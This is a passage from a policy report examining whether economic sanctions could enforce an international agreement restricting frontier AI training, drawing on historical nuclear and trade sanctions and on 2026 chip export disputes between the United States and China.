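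### Whom a broad ban would hurt

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. TechInformed (2026) reported a later government estimate of just over 21 percent of businesses for the second quarter of 2026. Reported use is higher among individuals than among firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 percent of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

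These surveys count a firm whose staff use a chatbot to tidy their emails the same as a bank that relies on AI to approve payments, so they are a poor guide to how much damage a cut-off would do. They also describe the United States, and a holdout might use AI less. Most firms rent AI from other companies, so a ban on new chips would affect them slowly, through higher prices and scarcer capacity, while a ban on AI services would affect them at once.

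A small version of such a cut-off took place in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around their safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* The order also covered many of the engineers who build American models. Foreign-born staff make up as much as 70 percent of the technical workforce at leading laboratories.

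The department reversed the ban on one of the models, but Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the ban had already damaged foreign customers' trust. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so at most the ban helped Z.ai market it. The episode is stronger evidence that such restrictions are hard to target. An order meant for one group of users cut off every user, because the supplier had no quick way to tell them apart.

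Nuclear sanctions have usually tried to spare civilians through humanitarian exemptions. The best-known example is the UN Security Council's embargo on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell oil and buy food, medicine and other civilian goods with proceeds held in a UN-controlled account. A Council committee reviewed the contracts.

Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, the average food ration in Iraq rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 kilocalories a day, by the UN's count. Dual-use goods caused the most trouble. Any member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold, and the United States often did, over items such as pumps and chemicals for treating water. By 2002 holds covered about $5 billion of goods. The Council then adopted a list of suspect items and let most other goods through with much less scrutiny.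 An inquiry led by Paul Volcker later found that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks, equal to roughly 3 percent of the $64 billion in oil sales.

The food exemption fed people with modest leakage, mainly because officials could tell wheat from centrifuge parts. They could not sort chips this way, because the same chips can serve a hospital and train a prohibited model. Suppose a coalition let a holdout's hospitals import 1,000 H100s, and the hospitals left them idle for eight hours each night. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, training during those hours would pass the threshold for prohibited training in about 35 nights. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power has a similar civilian exemption for systems that recommend products or videos, and the exemption depends on the supplier knowing what its customers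 are running.

A coalition could instead keep the chips in member states and sell AI services to the holdout state. A hospital there could send scans to a model in a member state, and the model's operator could refuse other work. This would resemble selling finished reactor fuel to a country without an enrichment plant. But it would put patient records under foreign control and leave hospitals open to a sudden cut-off, so a suspicious government might well refuse.

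### What sellers and other countries lose

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Those sales were only about 2 percent of the company's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter (Nvidia's own results). The chips Chinese companies rent abroad matter more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10 to 14 percent of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

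Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other buyers were already waiting. If so, an AI chip ban costs sellers little while chips are scarce. Once supply caught up with demand, sellers would lose more and have more reason to lobby against the ban. A coalition might therefore overestimate its unity if it judged by the calm of 2026.

Nvidia lobbied for years against limits on its chip sales to China, even when demand was strong. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. After months of lobbying, the government agreed to license the H200 but refused his request to sell the newer Blackwell chips. Lobbying makes it less likely that sanctions will follow and last (p in the deterrence formula), and a target that sees it happening may decide to wait the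 sanctions out. American pressure on France in the 1970s threatened the sale of a few reprocessing plants, whereas an AI chip ban would threaten an industry whose largest firm takes in more than $100 billion a quarter.

Officials used the conditions on H200 licences to try to separate acceptable buyers from others. Besides the testing requirement, exports to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and buyers had to follow screening procedures, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all three of which run very large consumer services and also train AI models. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. With that many, a company could pass MIRI's threshold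 in 28 hours, and none of the listed conditions would reveal whether it had.

Beijing was also restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. China had more than 2 million H100-equivalents by a rough estimate, so letting the H200s in would have increased its computing power by about a quarter. A target state that wants to make its own chips may refuse a civilian exemption that its companies asked for.

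Other countries have their own reasons to resist a ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national AI model and a prominent model from the United Arab Emirates both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that erratic American policy gives middle powers good reason not to depend on technology they do not control. Secondary sanctions on buyers of a defector's AI would push such governments to give up a product they had chosen partly to protect themselves from this sort of pressure.

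### Where to draw the line

Any sanction narrower than a general trade ban needs a rule for what it covers. Governments and researchers have proposed several, and each leaves a different gap.

A compute threshold prohibits only training runs above a certain size. It becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that developers can now give a finished model new abilities without another training run, by letting it use more computing power on each answer. A developer can also spread a run across several firms or countries. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the coalition would still have to work out which goods to withhold, and it could not enforce the threshold without knowing what a cluster has been doing. A member state might allow that monitoring, but a state that never joined has no duty to, so the coalition would have to estimate the size of its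 runs from outside.

Cluster size is easier to observe. But big consumer services also need big clusters, so a limit high enough to spare them also spares the frontier project, while a low one forces banks and universities to ask for permission. An operator can also divide its chips among sites, which is why the American rule counts linked data centres as one. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether two buildings are linked.

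Blacklisting named firms has worked reasonably well against nuclear programmes, where the main buyer is often a state agency with no consumers. Leading AI developers, however, are often also cloud companies. Blacklisting all of Alibaba would affect the many shops and manufacturers that use its cloud. Blacklisting one unit, as Washington did in November 2026, encourages the company to move the work to another. New front companies are cheap to create, and governments can be slow to notice them or reluctant to act.

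Engineers could build location checks into AI chips to help enforce sanctions. In such a check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would not reveal what an authorised chip was computing, and an owner could disconnect the chip.

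A chip with a remote shut-off stops working unless its maker renews a licence. This would be one of the few ways to deny a state chips it already has. But it would work only on chips built with the feature, so the millions already installed would keep running. Switching off a shared cluster would also stop any civilian services that ran on it. Foreign buyers would have a strong reason to choose chips without the switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had tracking and shut-off functions. Nvidia denied the claims, but the suspicion gave Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips.

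Import bans on a defector's AI services target the project's revenue. They can work against a company that sells subscriptions abroad, but they do much less to one that publishes its model weights, since customers can run the model on their own machines, leaving no import to stop. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, about 61 percent of usage among the leading models in 2026. The two figures may not be measured on the same base, and OpenRouter's users are not typical of all businesses, but a ban on models this popular would fall heavily on the sanctioning state's own firms. A government that wanted AI for its army might not care about losing the export income.

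Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds with limits on what users can ask a model to do and checks on who rents cloud computing. Evading all three would probably take more effort than evading one, but each added control also affects more civilian users. Chatham House also concedes that the controls work only while Washington or Beijing wants to maintain them, because American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure.

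### Is nuclear non-proliferation the wrong model?

Some critics think these difficulties show that governments should stop modeling AI policy on nuclear policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. First, AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, no input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips get past export controls, rivals learn to make them, and anyone can copy software. Third, AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, while even one crude nuclear weapon immediately changes a country's position. The article concludes that standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications, are better models than an export cartel.

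The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because almost no state can make an advanced AI chip without foreign machines, whereas states with their own uranium ore, such as North Korea, have built nuclear weapons. The argument about copying is stronger, since software can be copied without a factory.

Supporters of control answer the other two grounds by arguing that AI in general doesn't need to be controlled. The MIRI draft, for example, leaves most uses of existing models alone and concentrates on the training of new, more capable ones. Daley thinks training compute is still sensible to monitor in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. AI Frontiers also acknowledges that superintelligence, if anyone could build it, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. Its value would then be more like that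 of a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe's history of rockets lends this reply some support. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because their space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites as their missiles. By the early 1970s most missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart from above. Arms control became easier even though the politics of dual use had not changed. AI training could become similarly distinct from everyday use, since training a large model takes thousands of closely linked chips, while a finished model can run on a small group. A coalition might then sell chips that work only in small groups, so that buyers could use AI models but not train large ones.

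Training relies more on fast links between chips than everyday use does, so a limit on link speeds could target training while mostly sparing civilian uses. The American export controls of 2022 came close to this, but engineers have so far been able to work around the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which had slower links to comply with it.

Being able to see a site also helps less with sanctions than with inspection. Satellites may show that a holdout has built a 100-megawatt data centre, but its government can say that the site serves banks, and this may often be true. Daley notes that the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products and military work. Visibility makes the coalition more likely to detect a project, but doesn't give it a way to penalise the project without also penalising the banks.

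How hard it is to target sanctions depends on which models are dangerous. If only frontier models are dangerous, and training them continues to require enormous sites, a coalition can monitor a few dozen sites and leave ordinary users mostly alone. If older capabilities are dangerous too, controls will have to extend, as training costs fall, to machines that a hospital group or a regional bank might own.

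## When the defector is a great power

Training a frontier model takes chips, engineers and money, so the states most able to defy an AI regime are also among the hardest to punish. The United States and China come first, because their companies already train these models. Middle powers that own many chips or could afford them come next, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are planning data centres, and industrial countries like France, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Small states matter less for now, although falling training costs or a generous supplier could change that.

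### What size changes

A large economy loses a smaller share of its income to a given sanction. In 2024 exports of goods were worth about 60 percent of GDP in Taiwan, 37 percent in South Korea, 19 percent in China and 7 percent in the United States. If the United States lost all its goods exports, the lost sales would be about the same share of GDP as if South Korea lost a fifth of its own. A great power also has more trading partners, so some will probably stay out of the sanctions and buy what the others refuse.

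A government considering sanctions on a small state has to count only the trade it would give up, but one considering sanctions on China also has to guess what China would withhold in return. The more a coalition's members fear this retaliation, the lower the chance (p) that they impose sanctions after a defection and keep them in place.

Every UN member had a duty to apply the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such sanctions, including those against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions.

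Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States in the first UN talks on atomic energy, tried to remove that protection in June 1946, when only his country had the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Once the controls were working, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of the ones it had. States that broke the rules would have faced swift punishment, and no permanent member could have vetoed it.

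Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons first, and wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent, which it never got, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

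The veto clause may not have decided the outcome. Stalin already had a bomb project, and the plan would have let the United States keep its weapons during the transition. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, who had overseen the report that Baruch's plan built on, thought the punishment clause would only give Moscow a reason to refuse a treaty. His objection is strong because, even without a veto, a great power that broke the agreement could have ignored a vote against it, and the other members would still have had to choose between war and acceptance.

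### The Soviet Union, 1980 to 1982

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled sales of 17 million tons of grain in January 1980, which Soviet farms needed mainly to feed livestock. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold the Soviet Union grain, at times for about a quarter more than the American price. The Soviet Union also bought grain elsewhere, and its imports that year fell only a few million tons short of its plan. Washington spent more than $2 billion taking over exporters' contracts and supporting prices, and American farmers lost much of their share of the Soviet market. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, ended it in April 1981, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

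Reagan then quarreled with European governments over the pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended an American equipment ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies using American designs. The Europeans defied him, and he lifted the ban in November. The pipeline began delivering gas in 1984. The sanctions delayed the Soviet Union somewhat and forced it to use more of its own compressors. The American firm Caterpillar lost an order for about $90 million of pipe-laying tractors to its Japanese rival Komatsu.

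The US grain embargo and pipeline ban both failed largely because the Soviet Union could buy the goods from someone else. Advanced AI chips have far fewer sellers than grain or tractors, so these cases are weak evidence about whether cutting off chips would work. They are better evidence about how long a government can keep sanctions in place. The embargo lasted about fifteen months and the extended pipeline ban about five, and in both cases the pressure to stop came from US voters or allies.

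### Pledges from China in the 1990s

Sanctions on China over missile sales worked better, because Washington asked for less. In 1991 it concluded that Chinese companies were supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a missile that can carry a warhead about 300 km. It responded by blocking exports of satellites and fast computers to China. Beijing promised to respect the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Washington lifted the sanctions in early 1992. It imposed similar sanctions in August 1993 after deciding that deliveries had continued.

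American officials expected the 1993 sanctions to block $400 million to $500 million of American exports a year, and satellite makers lobbied against them. The blocked goods were worth less than 0.1 percent of China's GDP, although Chinese rocket companies also stood to lose the business of launching American satellites. In October 1994 China agreed to stop exporting complete missiles of this class, and the United States again lifted the sanctions. The pledge did not cover parts or know-how, and by 1996 American intelligence believed that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory. A deal in November 2000 covered such help, and China published export rules for missile technology in 2002, but by then the United States had sanctioned another Chinese company.

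Three rounds of pressure over a decade led China to make progressively tighter promises, which it kept imperfectly. The United States wanted China to give up some sales, not its own missiles. France had made the same distinction in the 1970s, when it stopped selling reprocessing plants but kept its bomb. An AI coalition might similarly persuade a great power to stop supplying chips to holdouts well before it could persuade that power to stop training models.

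### India after the 1998 tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, triggering the sanctions required by the Glenn Amendment. The United States ended most aid, military sales and export finance, and the large industrial countries held up World Bank loans. In August India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Its economy grew by about 6 percent over the next year.

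The automatic penalty had made the threat more believable, but it proved inconvenient once it applied. In July Congress exempted credits for farm exports so that American wheat growers would not lose sales to Pakistan, which had tested its own weapons two weeks after India. In October Congress let the president waive other penalties, and Bill Clinton began doing so within weeks. George W. Bush lifted most of what remained in September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he wanted help from both countries against the Taliban. India had announced a moratorium on further tests, but it kept its weapons and never signed the treaty banning nuclear tests. Under the sanctions, India lost some finance and a few years of access to American technology.

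### Russia since 2022

The United States and its allies warned Russia from late 2021 that invading Ukraine would bring severe sanctions. Russia invaded in February 2022, and within days the allies froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following month that nobody could have predicted that step. If he was telling the truth, the harshest penalty could not have deterred the invasion, because the allies had not announced it. An AI coalition that keeps its penalties vague to preserve flexibility could repeat that mistake.

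The International Monetary Fund forecast in April 2022 that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by between 1 and 2 percent, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth slowed to about 1 percent in 2025. Sanctions still did damage that the growth figures don't capture. Russia lost most of its European gas market, sold oil at a discount and paid middlemen for Western electronics, and its central bank raised interest rates to 21 percent in 2024. European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros shielding households and firms from energy prices, which had risen largely because Russia cut its gas deliveries.

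China and India bought much of the Russian oil that Europe stopped buying. The European Union has tried to extend its sanctions to those who help Russia, and its July 2026 package listed 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. China restricted exports to 14 EU entities the next day, according to its Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Adding 14 EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist* (2026).

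The American attempt was bolder but did not last. In September 2026 Trump signed the Lindsey Graham Act, which authorised tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas. He waived the main penalties in October, days before they were due to start, after Vladimir Putin agreed to release diesel onto the world market, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Truly historic moment’*. Fuel prices had risen, largely because of the war on Iran. Miyares, in *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*, puts the promised diesel at less than two weeks of American demand and points out that Russia conceded nothing over Ukraine. A separate Treasury licence lets traders sell Russian diesel anywhere until April 2027. Russia won relief by offering something the United States wanted for unrelated reasons, much as Pakistan did in the 1980s.

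### China sanctions the United States

The United States was the target of the most effective recent sanctions against a great power. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other past 100 percent, China also began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, which go into the magnets in cars, missiles and motors. Some carmakers soon had to halt production lines. The two sides cut their tariffs steeply in May.

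The two governments clashed again that autumn. Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it, Beijing widened its rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. When Trump met Xi in Busan at the end of October, each government agreed to suspend its latest measures for a year. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says Chinese export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". It cites estimates that China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite in 2025.

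The dispute cost both countries. American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and other suppliers made up roughly two-thirds of the drop, according to McKinsey figures in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*. Laptops from South-East Asia cost 20 percent more on average than the Chinese ones they replaced. China lost American customers, but its total exports still grew. Rare-earth users had no comparable alternative, which seems to be why a small volume of trade mattered so much.

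The result is limited evidence that sanctions could keep a great power in an AI regime. Washington gave up tariffs and one extension of a blacklist, which it valued far less than leading in AI, and it kept its main chip controls throughout.

The truce now runs to 10 January 2027, and China has extended its pause on the minerals ban to 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing rules and a prohibition on sales for American military use remain. The day after China extended the pause, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Mineral supply has not fully recovered. In September the White House was still working with Beijing to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication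 channel*.

Smaller sanctions have continued during the truce, and Beijing has usually matched them in kind.

| 2026 | Sanction | China's reply |
|---|---|---|
| June | The Pentagon accused Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and others of supporting China's military, barring them from defence contracts | Ban on dual-use exports to 10 American defence companies |
| July | The EU listed 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies | Export restrictions on 14 EU entities |
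| October | The United States sanctioned five Chinese firms over AI trade secrets taken from Google | Draft rules for punishing foreign firms that take Chinese trade secrets |
| November | The United States restricted Chinese firms' renting of advanced chips abroad | A threat of countermeasures, followed by the longer pause on the minerals ban |

In June, China sanctioned 10 U.S. defense companies in retaliation, according to Associated Press' *China sanctions 10 U.S. defense companies in tit-for-tat response* (2026). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese firms tied to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had founded a Chinese start-up, after he was convicted of stealing trade secrets. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's AI achievements had anything to do with theft, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to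 ex-Google engineer* (2026). Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes draft rules that would let China bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there. In October, Beijing also proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies, some of them in AI. China is therefore acquiring the legal means to withhold AI technology from others, as the United States does from China.

The fear of retaliation has already changed American decisions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China has held back too. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the investment bank Natixis told Bloomberg that restoring the rare-earth controls would end the truce (The Straits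 Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Each government can deter some of the other's sanctions, which makes both less reliable at enforcing anything else.

### The threat against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American technology shares fell. The White House accused the company of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build it, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

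On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It claimed that American companies also distil Chinese models and promised "all measures necessary" in response to real harm. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry had every reason to stress this disagreement, but a sanction is harder to keep up when it deprives the sender's own companies of a cheap input.

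The sanctions Washington announced in October and November fell on firms other than Moonshot. Moonshot lost more from the rule on rented chips, which applies whether or not a company has copied a model. In October the Treasury also proposed tighter limits on American investment in Chinese AI (Associated Press, 2026). The July accusation concerned copying, so even if the threat had fully succeeded, Moonshot would still have been free to train the largest model it could.

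### Could middle powers sanction a superpower?

Under one proposal, middle powers would sign an agreement without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once its members represented at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. If a state then pursued more dangerous AI research outside the agreed inspections, members would escalate to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

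All members would impose each step at the same time, and the agreement would tie each step to a particular breach. This addresses two of the difficulties above, because a target could know the penalty in advance and no superpower could veto it. Retaliation would in theory fall on the whole coalition instead of on whichever member acted first. As more states joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, and the drafters hope that each superpower would eventually see joining as a way to weaken the other.

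The European Union and India together had about 21 percent of world GDP and 23 percent of world population in 2024, so they could meet both thresholds. The table shows what they could do on their own, using rounded trade figures for that year. The American figures include services, but the Chinese figures cover only goods.

| | Sanctions on the United States | Sanctions on China |
|---|---|---|
| Target's sales to the EU and India | About $730 billion, 2.5% of its GDP | About $640 billion, 3.4% of its GDP |
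| EU and Indian sales to the target | About $900 billion, 4% of their joint GDP | About $250 billion, 1% of their joint GDP |
| Main AI input they could withhold | ASML's lithography machines | ASML's older machines and servicing |
| What the target could withhold | AI chips, cloud services, chip design software, military support | Rare earths, gallium, graphite, manufactured parts |

If the target found other buyers for half of the lost sales, the United States would lose about 1.2 percent of GDP and China about 1.7 percent. Failed sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data caused an average loss of 1.6 percent. Adding Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would raise the sales at risk to more than 5 percent of GDP for each superpower, which is a serious threat in theory. But in a trade war with the United States, the EU and India would risk a larger share of their own income than of America's.

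Another problem with the thresholds is that they measure GDP and population rather than control over the supply of AI chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have about 7 percent of world GDP and under 3 percent of its population, far short of what the agreement requires. Yet they could stop most of the supply of new AI chips to American companies. South Korean firms make most high-bandwidth memory, and their American rival Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. A coalition that met both thresholds without Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have little to withhold except ASML's lithography machines, and withholding those would take years to affect the supply of chips.

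Even a complete cut-off of chip supplies would leave the United States with the chips it already has. One percent of the chips held by the five largest American owners could pass MIRI's threshold for prohibited training in under three hours. The United States could also retaliate with its own embargo, because ASML's machines contain American light sources and Korean and Taiwanese factories run on American tools and software. China has less to lose from a chip embargo, since it already does without EUV machines, but its foundries rely on Japanese materials and on Dutch engineers to service older equipment. Losing the materials and the servicing would reduce its output of Ascend chips within months or a few years, depending on its stocks.

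### Picking off the members

The main objection is that a superpower would deal with the coalition's members separately. It could offer one a tariff exemption, threaten another with the loss of military protection, and leave the rest to decide whether to continue the sanctions without them.

Suppose R is what a member would save by leaving, because the superpower stops punishing it. D is the penalty the remaining members would impose on it for leaving, W is the value it places on the coalition's success, and t is how much its departure would lower the chance of that success. The member stays if

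t × W > R − D

Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $60 billion, D is $40 billion and W is $1,000 billion. Leaving then saves the member R − D, or $20 billion. If its departure lowers the coalition's chance of success by one percentage point, staying is worth only 1% of W, or $10 billion, so it leaves. A country that makes the world's memory chips might lower the chance by five points, which makes staying worth $50 billion. But the superpower would gain most by getting that country to leave, and a further offer worth $40 billion would be enough, because it would raise the gain from leaving to $60 billion.

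The trade war of 2025 is a discouraging precedent for a coalition trying to sanction the United States. When Trump raised tariffs on nearly every country, China and Canada retaliated and most others bargained alone. The EU prepared counter-tariffs, held them back and accepted a 15 percent rate in July. Japan and South Korea made separate deals. South Korea, Japan and much of Europe also depend on American troops, and Miller found that dependence makes states yield, so their dependence would weaken the coalition.

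Middle powers sometimes hold out against economic pressure from a great power. From 2020 China restricted Australian coal, barley, wine and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Australia found other buyers for much of these exports and did not give in. China had removed nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024. But China had spared iron ore, which it could not easily replace, so Australia's losses were smaller than those a determined superpower could cause.

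The drafters concede that their first version does not deal with bilateral pressure. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, which would raise D, but they rely mainly on governments' conviction. They think a government is hard to tempt away if it believes that superintelligence would at best let one superpower dismantle its state, a belief that makes W enormous in the formula.

Members already suffering retaliation would have to give up still more trade to impose heavy penalties, and governments might refuse to join an agreement that was so expensive to leave. The argument from conviction is stronger, but few governments now hold the conviction it depends on, and an election can remove one that does. If most middle powers came to share it, their diplomats would probably also have persuaded many people in Washington and Beijing, and the coalition would need sanctions less.

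### When the two superpowers are the senders

Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement that reverses these positions. The United States and China together produced about 43 percent of world GDP in 2024, twice the middle-power threshold, and neither would veto UN sanctions against a holdout.

The United Arab Emirates buys American chips, hosts American forces and sells much of its oil in Asia. If both superpowers demanded that it stop a training run, it would have no comparable customer or protector to turn to. Russia would be harder to coerce, since it has a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons. But China buys about half of Russia's crude oil exports, and the sanctions imposed since 2022 have lacked Chinese help. China would still probably avoid pushing Russia to collapse, for the same reasons it kept North Korea supplied.

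Countries that share an aim may not agree on joint penalties. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to the White House. Their governments have not agreed on new UN sanctions to enforce that aim, and China still disputes the UN sanctions that returned in 2025. An AI agreement would have to keep its penalties separate from the two countries' bargaining over tariffs and minerals. Otherwise a holdout could wait for their next quarrel and offer one of them something it wanted, as Russia did with diesel.

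Economic sanctions would do much less to deter the regime's two sponsors, the United States and China, than to deter other states. If China secretly resumed large training runs, the United States could cut off trade, but it would lose its supply of Chinese minerals. China could also cut off trade if the United States defected. Either government would probably worry more about the other racing again than about sanctions. No Security Council vote could block a return to racing, but the regime would end once either country responded that way.

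## The expected prize and the time sanctions need

The great power in the invented example valued a successful AI project at $10 trillion, and at that value the assumed sanctions could not deter it unless the coalition also cut off its chip supply. A real government might value success at far more or far less, depending on what it expects advanced AI to do. It might also expect to finish the project before sanctions did much damage. AI may differ from the bomb more in these two respects than in cost or supply.

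### What a government expects to win

The highest valuations of the prize assume that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The usual argument is that AI would speed up AI research, so a small lead would grow until no rival could close it. The leader might then learn to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, in which case its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them.

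*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews who accepts this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to race for superintelligence. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

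Others expect a much smaller prize. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear state could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Some analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead, and others point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and manufacturing. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, since they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They note that American technology companies have done much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race. They thought Washington was not racing consistently either, because it had loosened its chip controls, but they wrote before it tightened them again in November 2026.

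The loss the coalition must threaten depends heavily on which of these beliefs the great power's government holds. Suppose it values lasting dominance at $100 trillion, or five years of its output. With the same chance of success (0.4) and the same cost ($500 billion), the coalition would have to threaten an extra expected loss of $39.5 trillion, or about two years of output. Iraq lost more than that, relative to its economy, in the 1990s and did not yield. If the government instead expects a gradual gain worth $2 trillion, an extra expected loss of just over $300 billion is enough, well below the $1.2 trillion from the more reliable threat in the earlier example.

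The middle-power proposal accepts that sanctions have this limit. It argues that diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if a coalition forms early. Once the superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, however, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete economic isolation may fail. At that stage the proposal relies on force, which it justifies as self-defence.

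The same belief affects the coalition. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects will be worried enough to punish another state's. That would make sanctions more likely after a violation. But a government that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance may not wait for sanctions to work, and *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that such a government may be tempted to start a preventive conflict.

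### The moratorium game

Critics of a ban on superintelligence usually argue that each state gains by racing, whatever the others do. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba to make this case, since its chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests the argument with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

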